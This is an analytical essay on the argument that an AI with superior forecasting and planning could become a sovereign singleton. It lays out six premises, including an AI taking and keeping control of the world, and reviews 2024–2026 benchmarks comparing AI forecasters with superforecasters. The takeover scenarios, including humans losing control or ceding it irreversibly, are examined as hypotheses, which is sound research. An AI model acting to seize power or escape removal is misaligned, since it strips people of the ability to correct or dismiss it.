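# Sovereign AI as a singleton: the argument from superior forecasting and planning, and its assumptions

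## What a singleton and a sovereign AI are, and how the argument runs

A sovereign AI singleton is a hypothetical world order in which one artificial intelligence makes the highest-level decisions and nobody has the power to remove it. Philosophers and AI researchers have debated the possibility since the early 2000s. One argument for it is that a machine much better than any person, company or government at forecasting the results of actions could also plan better. It might then outmanoeuvre everyone else, or people might give it authority because its judgment had proved better than theirs. The argument combines several claims with very different amounts of evidence, and people who accept some often reject others.

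The philosopher Nick Bostrom borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) uses it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

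Under this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine too strong for anyone to thwart. Bostrom even counts a moral code, provided that its followers favour one another and can detect cheats, so that holdouts gain by joining until everyone has joined. A singleton may contain many different people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal state does. If it is a machine, it might stay almost invisible and enforce only a few background conditions, such as basic security. All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that no participant can safely quit unilaterally.

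Bostrom holds that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and the danger he stresses is that it would have no rivals or neighbours. A state that ruins its economy loses ground to rivals, its people emigrate, and better-run neighbours give reformers a model to copy. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, though he attached no date to this prediction. He pointed to the long growth of political units from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. That trend is weak support for an AI singleton in particular, because it fits a federation of states just as well.

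### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The word "sovereign" comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which divides AI systems into four types. Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, described three of them in *Superintelligence 15* (2014). An oracle only answers questions. Bostrom's example of a narrow oracle is the pocket calculator. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. A member of the group suggested the industrial robot as a present-day example of a genie and an automated trading system as an example of a sovereign.

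Bostrom's remaining type is the tool, a system that its designers did not build to pursue goals. The standard example is Google Maps, which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put forward in a 2012 essay. Grace (2014) quotes the essay at length in *Superintelligence 16*. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. In Karnofsky's analysis, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. The tool then shows the result to a person, while the agent carries the action out.

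Karnofsky found this reassuring, because programmers who can separate calculating from acting can stop at the calculation. But one could also infer from the same analysis that a tool that forecasts and plans superbly already has most of what a sovereign needs, and that somebody only has to connect its output to the world. Grace argues that somebody might do so because every tool keeps a human in the loop, and if humans are slow and scarce compared with machines, there will be strong pressure to remove them. Bostrom regards the line between genies and sovereigns as fine, and thinks that each type could more or less emulate the others.

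On Grace's reading, an AI that held an office job and never took over anything would still count as a sovereign AI. "Sovereign" describes a system's mandate, while "singleton" describes who is in charge of the world, so there could be many sovereign AIs and no singleton, or a singleton that involves no AI. Governments and companies also use "sovereign AI" in a different sense, for data centres, chips and models under national ownership. In Ethical Bytes' *Who Should Control AI?* (2025), the podcast host Carter Considine finds this usage badly defined.

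### From Good to Bostrom

The idea that machines might out-think everyone is much older than the terms "singleton" and "sovereign AI". Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone begin their history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, with the computing pioneer Alan Turing. Most later versions of the idea rely on a mechanism that comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good held that human survival depends on the early building of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could in turn design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

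Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who popularized the phrase "technological singularity", reproduced Good's passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993). In it, Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought such a machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century. That prediction was wrong, which is more a reason to doubt Good's timing than to doubt the mechanism.

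Good's passage does not mention rivals, strategy or a seizure of power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, added strategy in a chapter for the volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2006). He complained that people who hear "superintelligence" imagine a machine that is very good at chess or mathematics, and overlook long-term strategy and the ability to predict and manipulate human social situations. To those who say that intelligence is no match for a gun or for money, he replied that intelligence produced both. He added that early humans had no impressive claws or teeth, and an observer could not have foreseen that their descendants would ride in tanks.

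The comparison shows that a gap in general intelligence between species can decide which one dominates. It is poor evidence about how much a mind gains from going further above the human level, because no such mind has been observed. Yudkowsky also came to treat part of this as unsettled, and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) posed the returns on reinvesting intelligence in more intelligence as open questions. Meanwhile, the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), had made preventing a catastrophe from Good's explosion its stated aim, as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues explain in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

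Bostrom's *Superintelligence* linked the idea of an intelligence explosion to that of a singleton. Its best-known comparison, as described on the Oxford Martin School's page for the book, is with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves. Humanity's fate could come to depend on a machine in the same way. Bostrom also supplied most of the terms people still use to debate the scenario. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain of interest, so a program that can only play chess does not count, however well it plays.

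Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Bostrom models its pace as the effort put into improving AI divided by the difficulty of improving it further. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), he calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. These labels can mislead newcomers, since a two-year takeoff counts as "moderate" but would seem extremely fast to legislators.

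A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) defines it more exactly as having effective countermeasures against all possible moves by one's opponents. By that definition, a country with the strongest army in the world has no decisive advantage if a weaker enemy can still destroy its cities with nuclear missiles. A group with a decisive advantage could still choose not to rule. According to *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), Bostrom considers a superintelligence with such an advantage more likely than a human group to form a singleton.

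The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several AIs or AI-equipped powers coexist and none dominates. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI could together surpass the rest of humanity's joint efforts and still not form a strategic unit, because different owners would direct different copies. She adds that new technologies usually end up spread out in this way. Takahashi distinguishes worlds in which treaties or politics hold back a would-be singleton from worlds in which the machines reach a limit first and become mutually dependent. Both are multipolar in terms of who rules.

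### The six premises

Put together from these sources, the argument that superior forecasting and planning leads to an AI singleton has six premises:

1. AI can forecast events in the world far better than people can.
2. Better forecasts become better long-range plans, even against opponents who are planning too.
3. One planner with this ability outdoes many separate people, firms and governments.
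4. AI can improve itself fast.
5. A lead over rivals then becomes decisive.
6. The AI would take control and keep it.

If all six premises are true, the result is a singleton headed by a sovereign AI. The premises are quite different kinds of claims. Anyone can test premise 1 today by scoring an AI's predictions against those of skilled humans. Premise 2 is harder to test, because opponents change their behaviour when they learn of a plan. Takahashi argues that a slight edge in prediction would not be enough here, because the computation that many problems require grows so steeply with their size that a competitor would need overwhelming superiority to be sure of an advantage. Premise 3 concerns organisation, and it could fail even if an AI forecast and planned better than any single human institution, because the AI would face all of them at once, many with AI of their own.

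Premises 4 and 5, which do not concern forecasting, come from Good's intelligence explosion and Bostrom's account of leads. The argument needs them because a planner that is merely better than everyone else could still lose to a coalition, or to a rival that later catches up. Forecasting is also only one of several advantages. Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers" useful for a takeover, as summarized in *Superintelligence 8* (Grace, 2014), includes economic productivity.

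Premise 6 is about what the AI would be disposed to do. An oracle with perfect foresight but no inclination to act would satisfy the other five premises and leave the world's governments in power. Current opinion also divides on this point. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert statements into three camps. Adherents of the "dominance doctrine" expect the first actor to build superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and they assume that its operators will keep it under control. Their singleton, if one forms, is a state or an alliance with an AI in its service. Adherents of the "extinction doctrine" largely agree about the pace of development but expect humans to lose control. The argument for an AI that rules in its own right therefore combines the dominance camp's view of how one actor gains a decisive lead with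 the extinction camp's view that humans lose control. Those in the "replacement" camp expect a great deal of automation but no technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others, so they reject premise 5.

People might also choose to give an AI the top position. This could happen without fast self-improvement, a decisive lead or any wish by the AI to seize power, so it does not depend on premises 4 to 6. Amadori and colleagues describe a gradual version, in which people cede control as AI systems replace them in economic, political and social roles. A government might first ask a system for forecasts, then follow its recommendations because they keep turning out well, and later stop employing the people who could have checked them. The handover could also be deliberate. Bostrom notes that support for a singleton could grow if global coordination problems became more pressing, and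 that a catastrophe could speed this up, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

Handing authority to AI creates a singleton only if the authority ends up with one system, or with several that act as one. If every country trusts a different AI, the outcome is multipolar. People must also lose the ability to take the authority back. As long as a parliament can dismiss the AI, the parliament is still the highest decision-maker, even if it rarely disagrees with the AI.

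### What the premises multiply to

Nobody has measured how likely the six premises are, but suppose, for illustration, that someone gives each a probability of 80%. If the premises are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. With 90% for each premise it is 53%, and with 50% it is under 2%. Even odds on the conclusion require about 89% for each premise. An argument can therefore be unlikely as a whole even if each premise sounds likely, which is a good reason to examine the premises one at a time.

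That calculation assumes the premises are independent, which is probably false. If AI turned out to be vastly more capable than people, better forecasts, better plans and fast self-improvement would all be more likely. For example, there might be a 75% chance that AI ability goes very far beyond the human level, with each premise 95% likely to be true if it does and 35% likely if it does not. Each premise is then still 80% likely overall, but the chance that all six hold is about 55%, more than double the earlier figure. In general, six premises at 80% each can have any joint probability from zero to 80%, depending on how they are related.

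Progress that supports one premise can also weaken another. If excellent forecasting becomes cheap, rivals will buy it too, so the progress that confirms premise 1 will make a decisive lead (premise 5) harder to get.

A more careful method is to give each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The rule for a chain of this kind is

P(all six) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × … × P(6, given 1 to 5)

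and it holds whether or not the premises are independent. Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, lays out a neighbouring set of questions in this conditional form: whether a superintelligent machine is possible, whether humans will build one if it is, whether a global hegemon will emerge if the takeoff is soft. Someone who gives 80% to every conditional step does arrive at 26%. The usual mistake is to judge premise 6 while still doubting premises 1 to 5, and so to count the same doubt several times. In the example with the common cause, the sixth premise rises from 80% to about 95% once the other five are known to be true.

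The answer also depends on how many steps one divides the argument into. Grace broke Bostrom's case for a relatively fast takeoff into ten steps, and said that she did not think it held. One of the ten is true by definition and three are intermediate or final conclusions, which leaves six that a critic could dispute. If each of those six is given a probability of 80% and treated as independent, premise 4 alone falls from 80% to 26%, and the whole chain drops to about 9%. This happens without any new evidence about AI, because any argument looks weak when it is divided into enough parts and each is slightly doubted.

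Finally, 26% would be the probability of only one route. If the premises are independent and each has an 80% chance of being true, premises 1 to 3 (forecasting, planning and the single planner's advantage) all hold about 51% of the time. In roughly half of those cases, at least one of the premises about self-improvement, the lead and the seizure of control fails. If people then irrevocably handed authority to a single AI in 30% of such cases, the total would rise from 26% to about 34%. Even this total omits cases where people hand over power to a system that only seems to forecast better than they do, which would not require premise 1 to be true.

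## How well AI forecasts now, compared with the best humans

Premise 1 holds that AI can forecast world events far better than people can. The usual human standard for testing this goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began collecting checkable political and economic predictions from experts in the 1980s. The experts did barely better than random guessing, according to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Tetlock later identified a small group of people with real skill, the superforecasters. Most claims about AI forecasting now compare a system with them or with similar professionals.

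### Scoring a forecast

The standard measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, write it as

BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where N is the number of questions, pᵢ the forecast for question i and oᵢ its outcome. Lower is better. Suppose someone gives 90% to an interest rate cut, which happens, 20% to a treaty, which nobody signs, and 70% to an election winner, who loses. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.49, and their average is 0.18. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. If the forecaster had given the losing candidate 95%, the average would have been about 0.32, so a single overconfident miss can make a good record look worse than coin-flipping. The score also rewards honesty, because someone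 who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by saying 70%.

Raw Brier scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. If only one event in ten on a list happens, a forecaster who answers 10% every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual events. If half the events happen, answering 50% every time scores 0.25, so a score of 0.15 on that list would show far more skill than 0.09 on the first. Scores also vary by topic. One version of the language model Claude that Li and colleagues tested scored 0.123 on weather questions and 0.205 on sport, a much bigger difference than they found between versions.

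Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares people and AI systems on the same questions. Its head-to-head score is zero if the two sides were equally accurate, and its sign shows which side did better. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, cannot do this on its benchmark, ForecastBench, because its superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024 and the AI systems have answered others since. The institute therefore estimates how hard each question was and subtracts that estimate from the forecaster's error.

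Many of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Dominus (2026) explains in *The Copier Line* that the measure of difficulty for these questions is the squared error of the market price. The superforecasters had a raw Brier score of 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173, where a score below zero means they beat the market.

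A fair test also needs events that have not happened yet. A language model trained in 2025 may remember who won an election in 2024. Telling it to search only for older news does not fully solve this, because search tools can let later information through. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) had to build a procedure to detect such leaks in their tests, and they also checked their results on markets that were still open. ForecastBench and Metaculus collect forecasts before the answers are known.

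### Inside an AI forecasting system

A language model working from memory is a mediocre forecaster. Li and colleagues gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without search or background material. On the questions that closed from mid-2025 onwards, four versions of Claude scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), while a constant forecast at the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored about 0.216. Newer versions did no better than older ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the test is weak evidence of how well the same models can forecast with access to the news.

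Forecasting companies therefore put a scaffold around the model. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes this as a program that uses prompts and tools to lead a model such as ChatGPT or Claude through a long research process. The firm Cassi AI had the top system on ForecastBench in July 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* outlines how it works. The system first breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them. For a question about whether a country will hold an election by June, these might cover the constitution, the electoral calendar and the government's recent statements. The system then retrieves material and filters it for relevance and recency. Several models each make a forecast, and a final model analyses their reasoning and produces one probability.

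A system like this needs many steps because single runs are unstable, according to Alur and colleagues at the investment firm Bridgewater. An agent can miss a key article or fix on the wrong base rate (how often events of that kind usually happen). Averaging many runs removes much of this noise. When the researchers had a model read all the forecasts and choose a final figure, it did worse than the plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. They got better results from a supervisor that finds where the agents disagree and runs further searches to settle those points.

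Their last step corrects a habit of hedging. Language models tend to pull their answers towards 50%, so that an event with a true probability of 85% may get a forecast of 60%. The remedy is to push every forecast away from the middle, and a simple version is

p′ = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

with a greater than 1. If a is 2, a forecast of 60% becomes 69%, 90% becomes about 99%, and 50% stays where it is. Developers choose the strength of the correction from past results.

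Some of the method is advice commonly given to human forecasters. Before giving a probability, Metaculus's own bots must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. Their prompt includes a reminder that the world changes slowly most of the time.

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that he thinks they are now close, mainly because they are so thorough. An AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's agent read Amharic election results in PDF files from Ethiopia's electoral board. He also lists weaknesses, such as that the agents cannot open some web pages and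 occasionally make mistakes with probability, but notes that human forecasters make some of the same mistakes.

### ForecastBench

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which the institute generates from templates and data series on topics such as share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. The other half are market questions taken from prediction platforms, such as whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia. Dataset questions suit a machine that can look up a lot of data and calculate base rates. Market questions more often need judgment about a one-off event, so the institute regards them as in some ways the better test of human-like skill.

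In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the two kinds of question together. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind entry. None of these is low enough to rule out equal accuracy, but a test on limited data can miss a real difference.

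On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, the first AI to do so under its developer's name. An anonymous entry also ranked above the median. AI had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, and by July, seventeen submissions ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard for those questions. Entries join that leaderboard once at least 225 of their questions have resolved, typically after about ten days, but must wait 50 days to join the main one. The institute expects many of the seventeen to stay ahead of the superforecasters.

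The published index turns these errors into a scale on which a perfect forecaster scores 100 and someone who always answers 50% scores 50. In October Harford gave the superforecasters' score as 68.9 and that of the best specialised AI systems as 68.8, both closer to 50 than to 100. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61.

### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

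Metaculus makes the more direct comparison in a series of tournaments now called FutureEval. A team of ten professional forecasters answers some of the same questions as the bots, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that nobody can copy them. Metaculus picks the ten bots on the opposing team by their scores on other questions, to avoid choosing bots that got lucky on the shared ones. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the latest round by 0.26 points per question, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. The table gives the bot team's head-to-head score in each round that included a human comparison. Negative scores mean that the professionals did better.

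| Round | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

The bots showed no clear progress through the first four rounds, then closed nearly all of their gap with the best humans within a year. The change from spring to summer is not statistically significant (p = 0.784), and the summer result is less precise than the spring one.

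In spring, according to Metaculus, the professionals outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The bot team was behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and ahead by 3.47 points on numerical ones, though there were only 21 of those. The best individual forecasters are still human. Wilson found that four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer, while Metaculus had counted nine in spring. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far worse than a team of the best ten.

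Bots and people also compete against each other in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. Preseen's system came third in the Spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the Summer Cup still running, a bot named laertes led with about 661 points, ahead of two human entrants with 621 and 588. De Neufville counted AI systems in five of the top ten places that day, though he compares such results to exhibition matches.

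A high place in the Cup depends partly on answering nearly all the questions. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd in a Spring Cup field of more than 1,100. According to Metaculus, it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, so nearly everyone it beat had answered fewer questions. Answering more questions does not explain how a bot could lead the whole field, because it would also have to outscore the humans who answered the most.

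### The 2024 baseline

The sharpest public criticism of ForecastBench comes from Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. Its *Not So Fast*, published in July 2026 about a week after the parity announcement, mainly criticizes the institute for comparing constantly improving machines with human forecasts from July 2024. Those forecasters also worked mostly alone and did little updating, although superforecasters normally rely heavily on discussion and updating. The company cites a randomized trial in which teams consistently beat individuals.

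The human benchmark is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, so it gains from combining their forecasts but not from discussion. On market questions, both the AI systems and the superforecasters forecast only once, so neither can update their forecasts.

The age of the human forecasts, which date from 2024, is harder to dismiss. Comparing them with newer AI forecasts depends on adjusting for question difficulty, and the Forecasting Research Institute admits that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. Dominus found that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026. Their published index on those questions had fallen by 4.7 points in four months because the index was rescaled, although no forecast had changed. The adjusted scores stayed fixed, so they are safer to compare. Dominus also tested whether the 2024 questions happened to favour the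 humans and found almost no effect. The comparison still assumes that beating the market was as hard in 2024 as it is now. If the markets have become more accurate since then, the benchmark could understate what AI can do.

The best reply to Good Judgment is FutureEval, which compares fresh human forecasts with AI forecasts on identical questions. Good Judgment itself praised Metaculus for this in July, and cited Metaculus's professional forecasters as beating the machines "by a large margin". Less than six weeks later, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported that most of that margin had disappeared in the spring results.

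The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In mid-October, Harford wrote that the institute was still gathering human forecasts. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still relied on the July comparison, though Alexander had talked to people at the institute. As of early December, no result from the new round appears to be public.

### Copying the market price

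A second objection is that the AI systems may contribute little themselves. On market questions, ForecastBench shows every forecaster the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, so a system could look skilled by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

Dominus reports that, without the market price, the institute's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the index for market questions, hardly better than answering 50% every time. With the price they scored 68.1, still below the 70.93 they would have got by copying the price. Of the 527 entrants Dominus then tested against the market price, 442 did significantly worse, and none was reliably better after a correction for the number of tests. The correction is needed because, among hundreds of entrants with no real advantage,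 a few will look good by luck.

Two entrants came close: Cassi's system, with an adjusted score of −0.0220, and the superforecasters, with −0.0173. Each beat the market when tested separately (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus considers separate tests fair because others had singled out these two entrants beforehand. The test was also slightly harder than "the price they were shown" suggests, because it used the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate. About half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which left little room for improvement.

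The superforecasters saw the prices too, and at least one of them wrote that the current price seemed about right. AI's parity with people on this benchmark therefore can't be dismissed as copying, but it is parity in making small improvements to a forecast that a crowd has already produced.

Other evidence suggests that AI adds some information of its own. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets. It was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two beat the market alone, which would not happen if the system only copied the market. Several startups also report large profits on prediction markets.

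Good Judgment cites a less favourable test of AI by the *Financial Times*, on US Federal Reserve interest rate decisions. An AI system only matched the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market data. The company says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they put the probability of a rate cut at 100% while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% reduces the squared error by only 0.0064, so it would take many such decisions to establish an advantage.

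This objection matters more for the singleton argument than for the contest between humans and machines, because an AI that rules or plans for the world would constantly need forecasts on questions that nobody is betting on. The FutureEval results are more encouraging for premise 1, since the bots could not see the professionals' answers, although they could still look for betting-market prices elsewhere.

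### Parity or superiority

Alexander writes that AI forecasters now "equal or beat" top human performance on traditional questions. There is good evidence that they equal it, but the evidence that they beat it is mostly Cassi's place on market questions and the bots' success in the Cup. Cassi leads the superforecasters by 0.0047 on the adjusted scale, while the 95% interval around each score is more than 0.03 wide. The institute considers its results more consistent with parity than with AI outperforming people. AI superiority is most plausible on dataset questions, where many entries now rank above the superforecasters.

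Premise 1 requires AI to be far better than people, and as of December 2026 nobody has shown that for forecasts of world events in general. Both contests mostly cover the next few weeks or months, and an AI that matches the best humans can still share their large errors. Alexander notes that top human and AI forecasters this summer gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2026, and it then solved one. AI has been catching up quickly, though, and the professionals' lead on Metaculus fell from 20 points to about one in a year. That does not show that progress will continue past the human level, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that AI will not get meaningfully beyond it.

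AI is already clearly cheaper and faster than human superforecasters. A team of superforecasters takes weeks and charges thousands of dollars, by Alexander's estimate, so few organisations can afford to ask them about every option they are considering. An equally accurate AI could examine hundreds of options in a day. But to choose between them, it would have to forecast what would happen if someone took a particular action. The institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and the experts Alexander consulted believe that AI still trails the best superforecasters on them.

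## How far beyond human forecasters an AI could get

AI roughly matches the best human forecasters, but premise 1 requires more than that. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will go no further. They think the human mind is limited mainly by its speed. Chess rewards fast calculation, so a person who teams up with a chess program can hardly do better than follow its moves. Most real tasks don't need such speed, and they argue that in many of them people already perform close to a limit that the task itself sets.

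They call the error that remains at that limit "irreducible error", meaning the unavoidable error that comes from randomness in the events themselves. Their two examples are forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They don't settle how much allowance to make for known human weaknesses such as poor calibration (giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen), so if an AI won mainly by being better calibrated, people could argue about whether the prediction had failed.

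The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. The group, which expects very fast AI progress, argues that people would have put the limit at professional pundits in 1980, at individual superforecasters in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters without software in 2020. This is a good argument against being confident that today's best forecasting is the best possible. It is weaker evidence that much room for improvement remains, because improvements can get smaller as forecasting nears a limit, and the group concedes that the remaining room may be small.

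In July 2026, Alexander proposed using the prediction as a test. If AI forecasters match the best humans and then plateau, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right that AI will not become vastly better than people at persuasion or research. If scores keep rising far beyond the best humans, we should expect AI to far surpass people in other skills too. Alexander usually disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but had found no decisive refutation of this prediction. He expected to have a fairly good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

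AGI Friday's newsletter post *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026) argues that a flat result would not show that superintelligence is harmless. It gives the example of Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, so AI will never be better at it than people. The post predicts that AI will become slightly superhuman at forecasting and wildly superhuman at most other things. In that case, premise 1 would fail in its strong form, but premise 4, on fast self-improvement, could still be true.

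Even the flattening may be hard to detect. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate that a forecaster whose true edge over the market is 0.02 on the Brier score needs about 350 resolved questions to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. An edge of 0.01 takes about four times as many. If little room for improvement remains, Alexander's two years may be too short to tell whether accuracy has stopped improving or is still improving slowly.

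### Which errors can shrink

Suppose an event has a true probability q and a forecaster says p. The expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A perfect forecaster can bring the first term to zero, but the second remains. The second term is 0.21 for an event with a true probability of 70% and about 0.01 for one at 99%, so the irreducible error depends heavily on the questions.

Over many questions, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov split the score with a formula published in 1973 by Allan Murphy:

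Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Uncertainty is ō(1 − ō), where ō is the share of events that happened. Calibration error is the average squared gap, across groups of similar forecasts, between each group's forecast and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and ō, so it is higher for forecasters who are better at telling likely events from unlikely ones.

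Suppose 50 of 100 border disputes lead to fighting. Someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. An analyst sorts the disputes into 50 dangerous ones, of which 40 lead to fighting, and 50 calmer ones, of which 10 do. If the analyst forecasts 80% for each dangerous dispute and 20% for each calmer one, discrimination is 0.09 and the score is 0.16. An overconfident colleague who sorts the disputes the same way but forecasts 95% and 5% has a calibration error of 0.0225 and scores about 0.18.

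An AI can remove calibration error fairly easily by correcting its forecasts against past results, but in this example that improves the score by only 0.0225. Larger gains have to come from discrimination. Suppose intercepted orders show that half of the dangerous disputes are certain to end in fighting and the other half have a 60% chance of it, while half of the calm disputes have no chance and the other half have a 40% chance. The best possible score then falls from 0.16 to 0.12 because the forecaster has more information, not because it reasons better. Part of the error that is irreducible for a newspaper reader is therefore reducible for an intelligence agency, or for an AI with access to one.

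It is hard to establish how close the best humans are to the floor, because history runs only once. If an event given a 70% chance happens, nobody can tell whether its true probability was 70% or 90%. Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, got round this by using an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity, the strategy game FreeCiv and an epidemic model. They paused each simulation, gave 24 language models a written report on it and asked for forecasts. They then continued the simulation from that point, usually 1,000 times with different random numbers. The share of runs in which an event happens is a close estimate of its true probability, so they could measure the avoidable error (p − q)² by itself.

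The avoidable error was large. On FreeCiv questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, it averaged 0.141, and the best model's was 0.103. Using the frequency of similar events in other games as the forecast would have given 0.074. The models did better in the city game, where 17 of the 24 beat that kind of baseline, and more capable models were better at discrimination in both games. In the epidemic, a standard set of equations using only facts in the report beat all but seven models, so the models had not made full use of the information they were given.

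Still, these results are weak evidence about the best AI forecasting systems. Lee and colleagues mostly used the lowest reasoning settings available. The models also saw only a report, while the replays started from the complete state of the simulation, so some of the measured error may come from missing facts. The experiment also can't show how much better than human experts a forecaster could be, because only models took part.

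### Chaos, secrets and rare events

In a chaotic system, tiny errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially. The time until a forecast becomes useless is

doubling time × log₂(largest tolerable error / starting error)

If errors double every two days, measuring a thousand times more accurately extends the useful forecast by about 20 days, because an error takes about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold (2¹⁰ is 1,024). A millionfold improvement adds about 40 days and a billionfold one about 60. A more intelligent forecaster may build a better model of the system, but once the model is right, more intelligence doesn't slow the growth of the error.

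In *Myth of the AI Oracle*, Brenner (2026), a former head of US counterintelligence policy, applies this to politics. Brenner quotes the discoverer of the "butterfly effect" in weather forecasting, who concluded that precise forecasts very far ahead seem impossible. The AGI Friday post likewise argues that most questions people care about are roughly as hard to predict as next month's weather. It cites a study of American football, baseball and film revenues, in which prediction markets were only slightly more accurate than polls and very simple statistical models.

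But chaos limits some forecasts much more than others. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next July, but everyone knows that July will be warmer than January. Politics is probably similar. A coup might depend on whether one officer loses his nerve, while the number of pensioners in 20 years is already largely settled. Nobody appears to have measured how fast errors double in political forecasts, so the weather comparison is evidence that a ceiling exists, but we can't use it to estimate how high the ceiling is.

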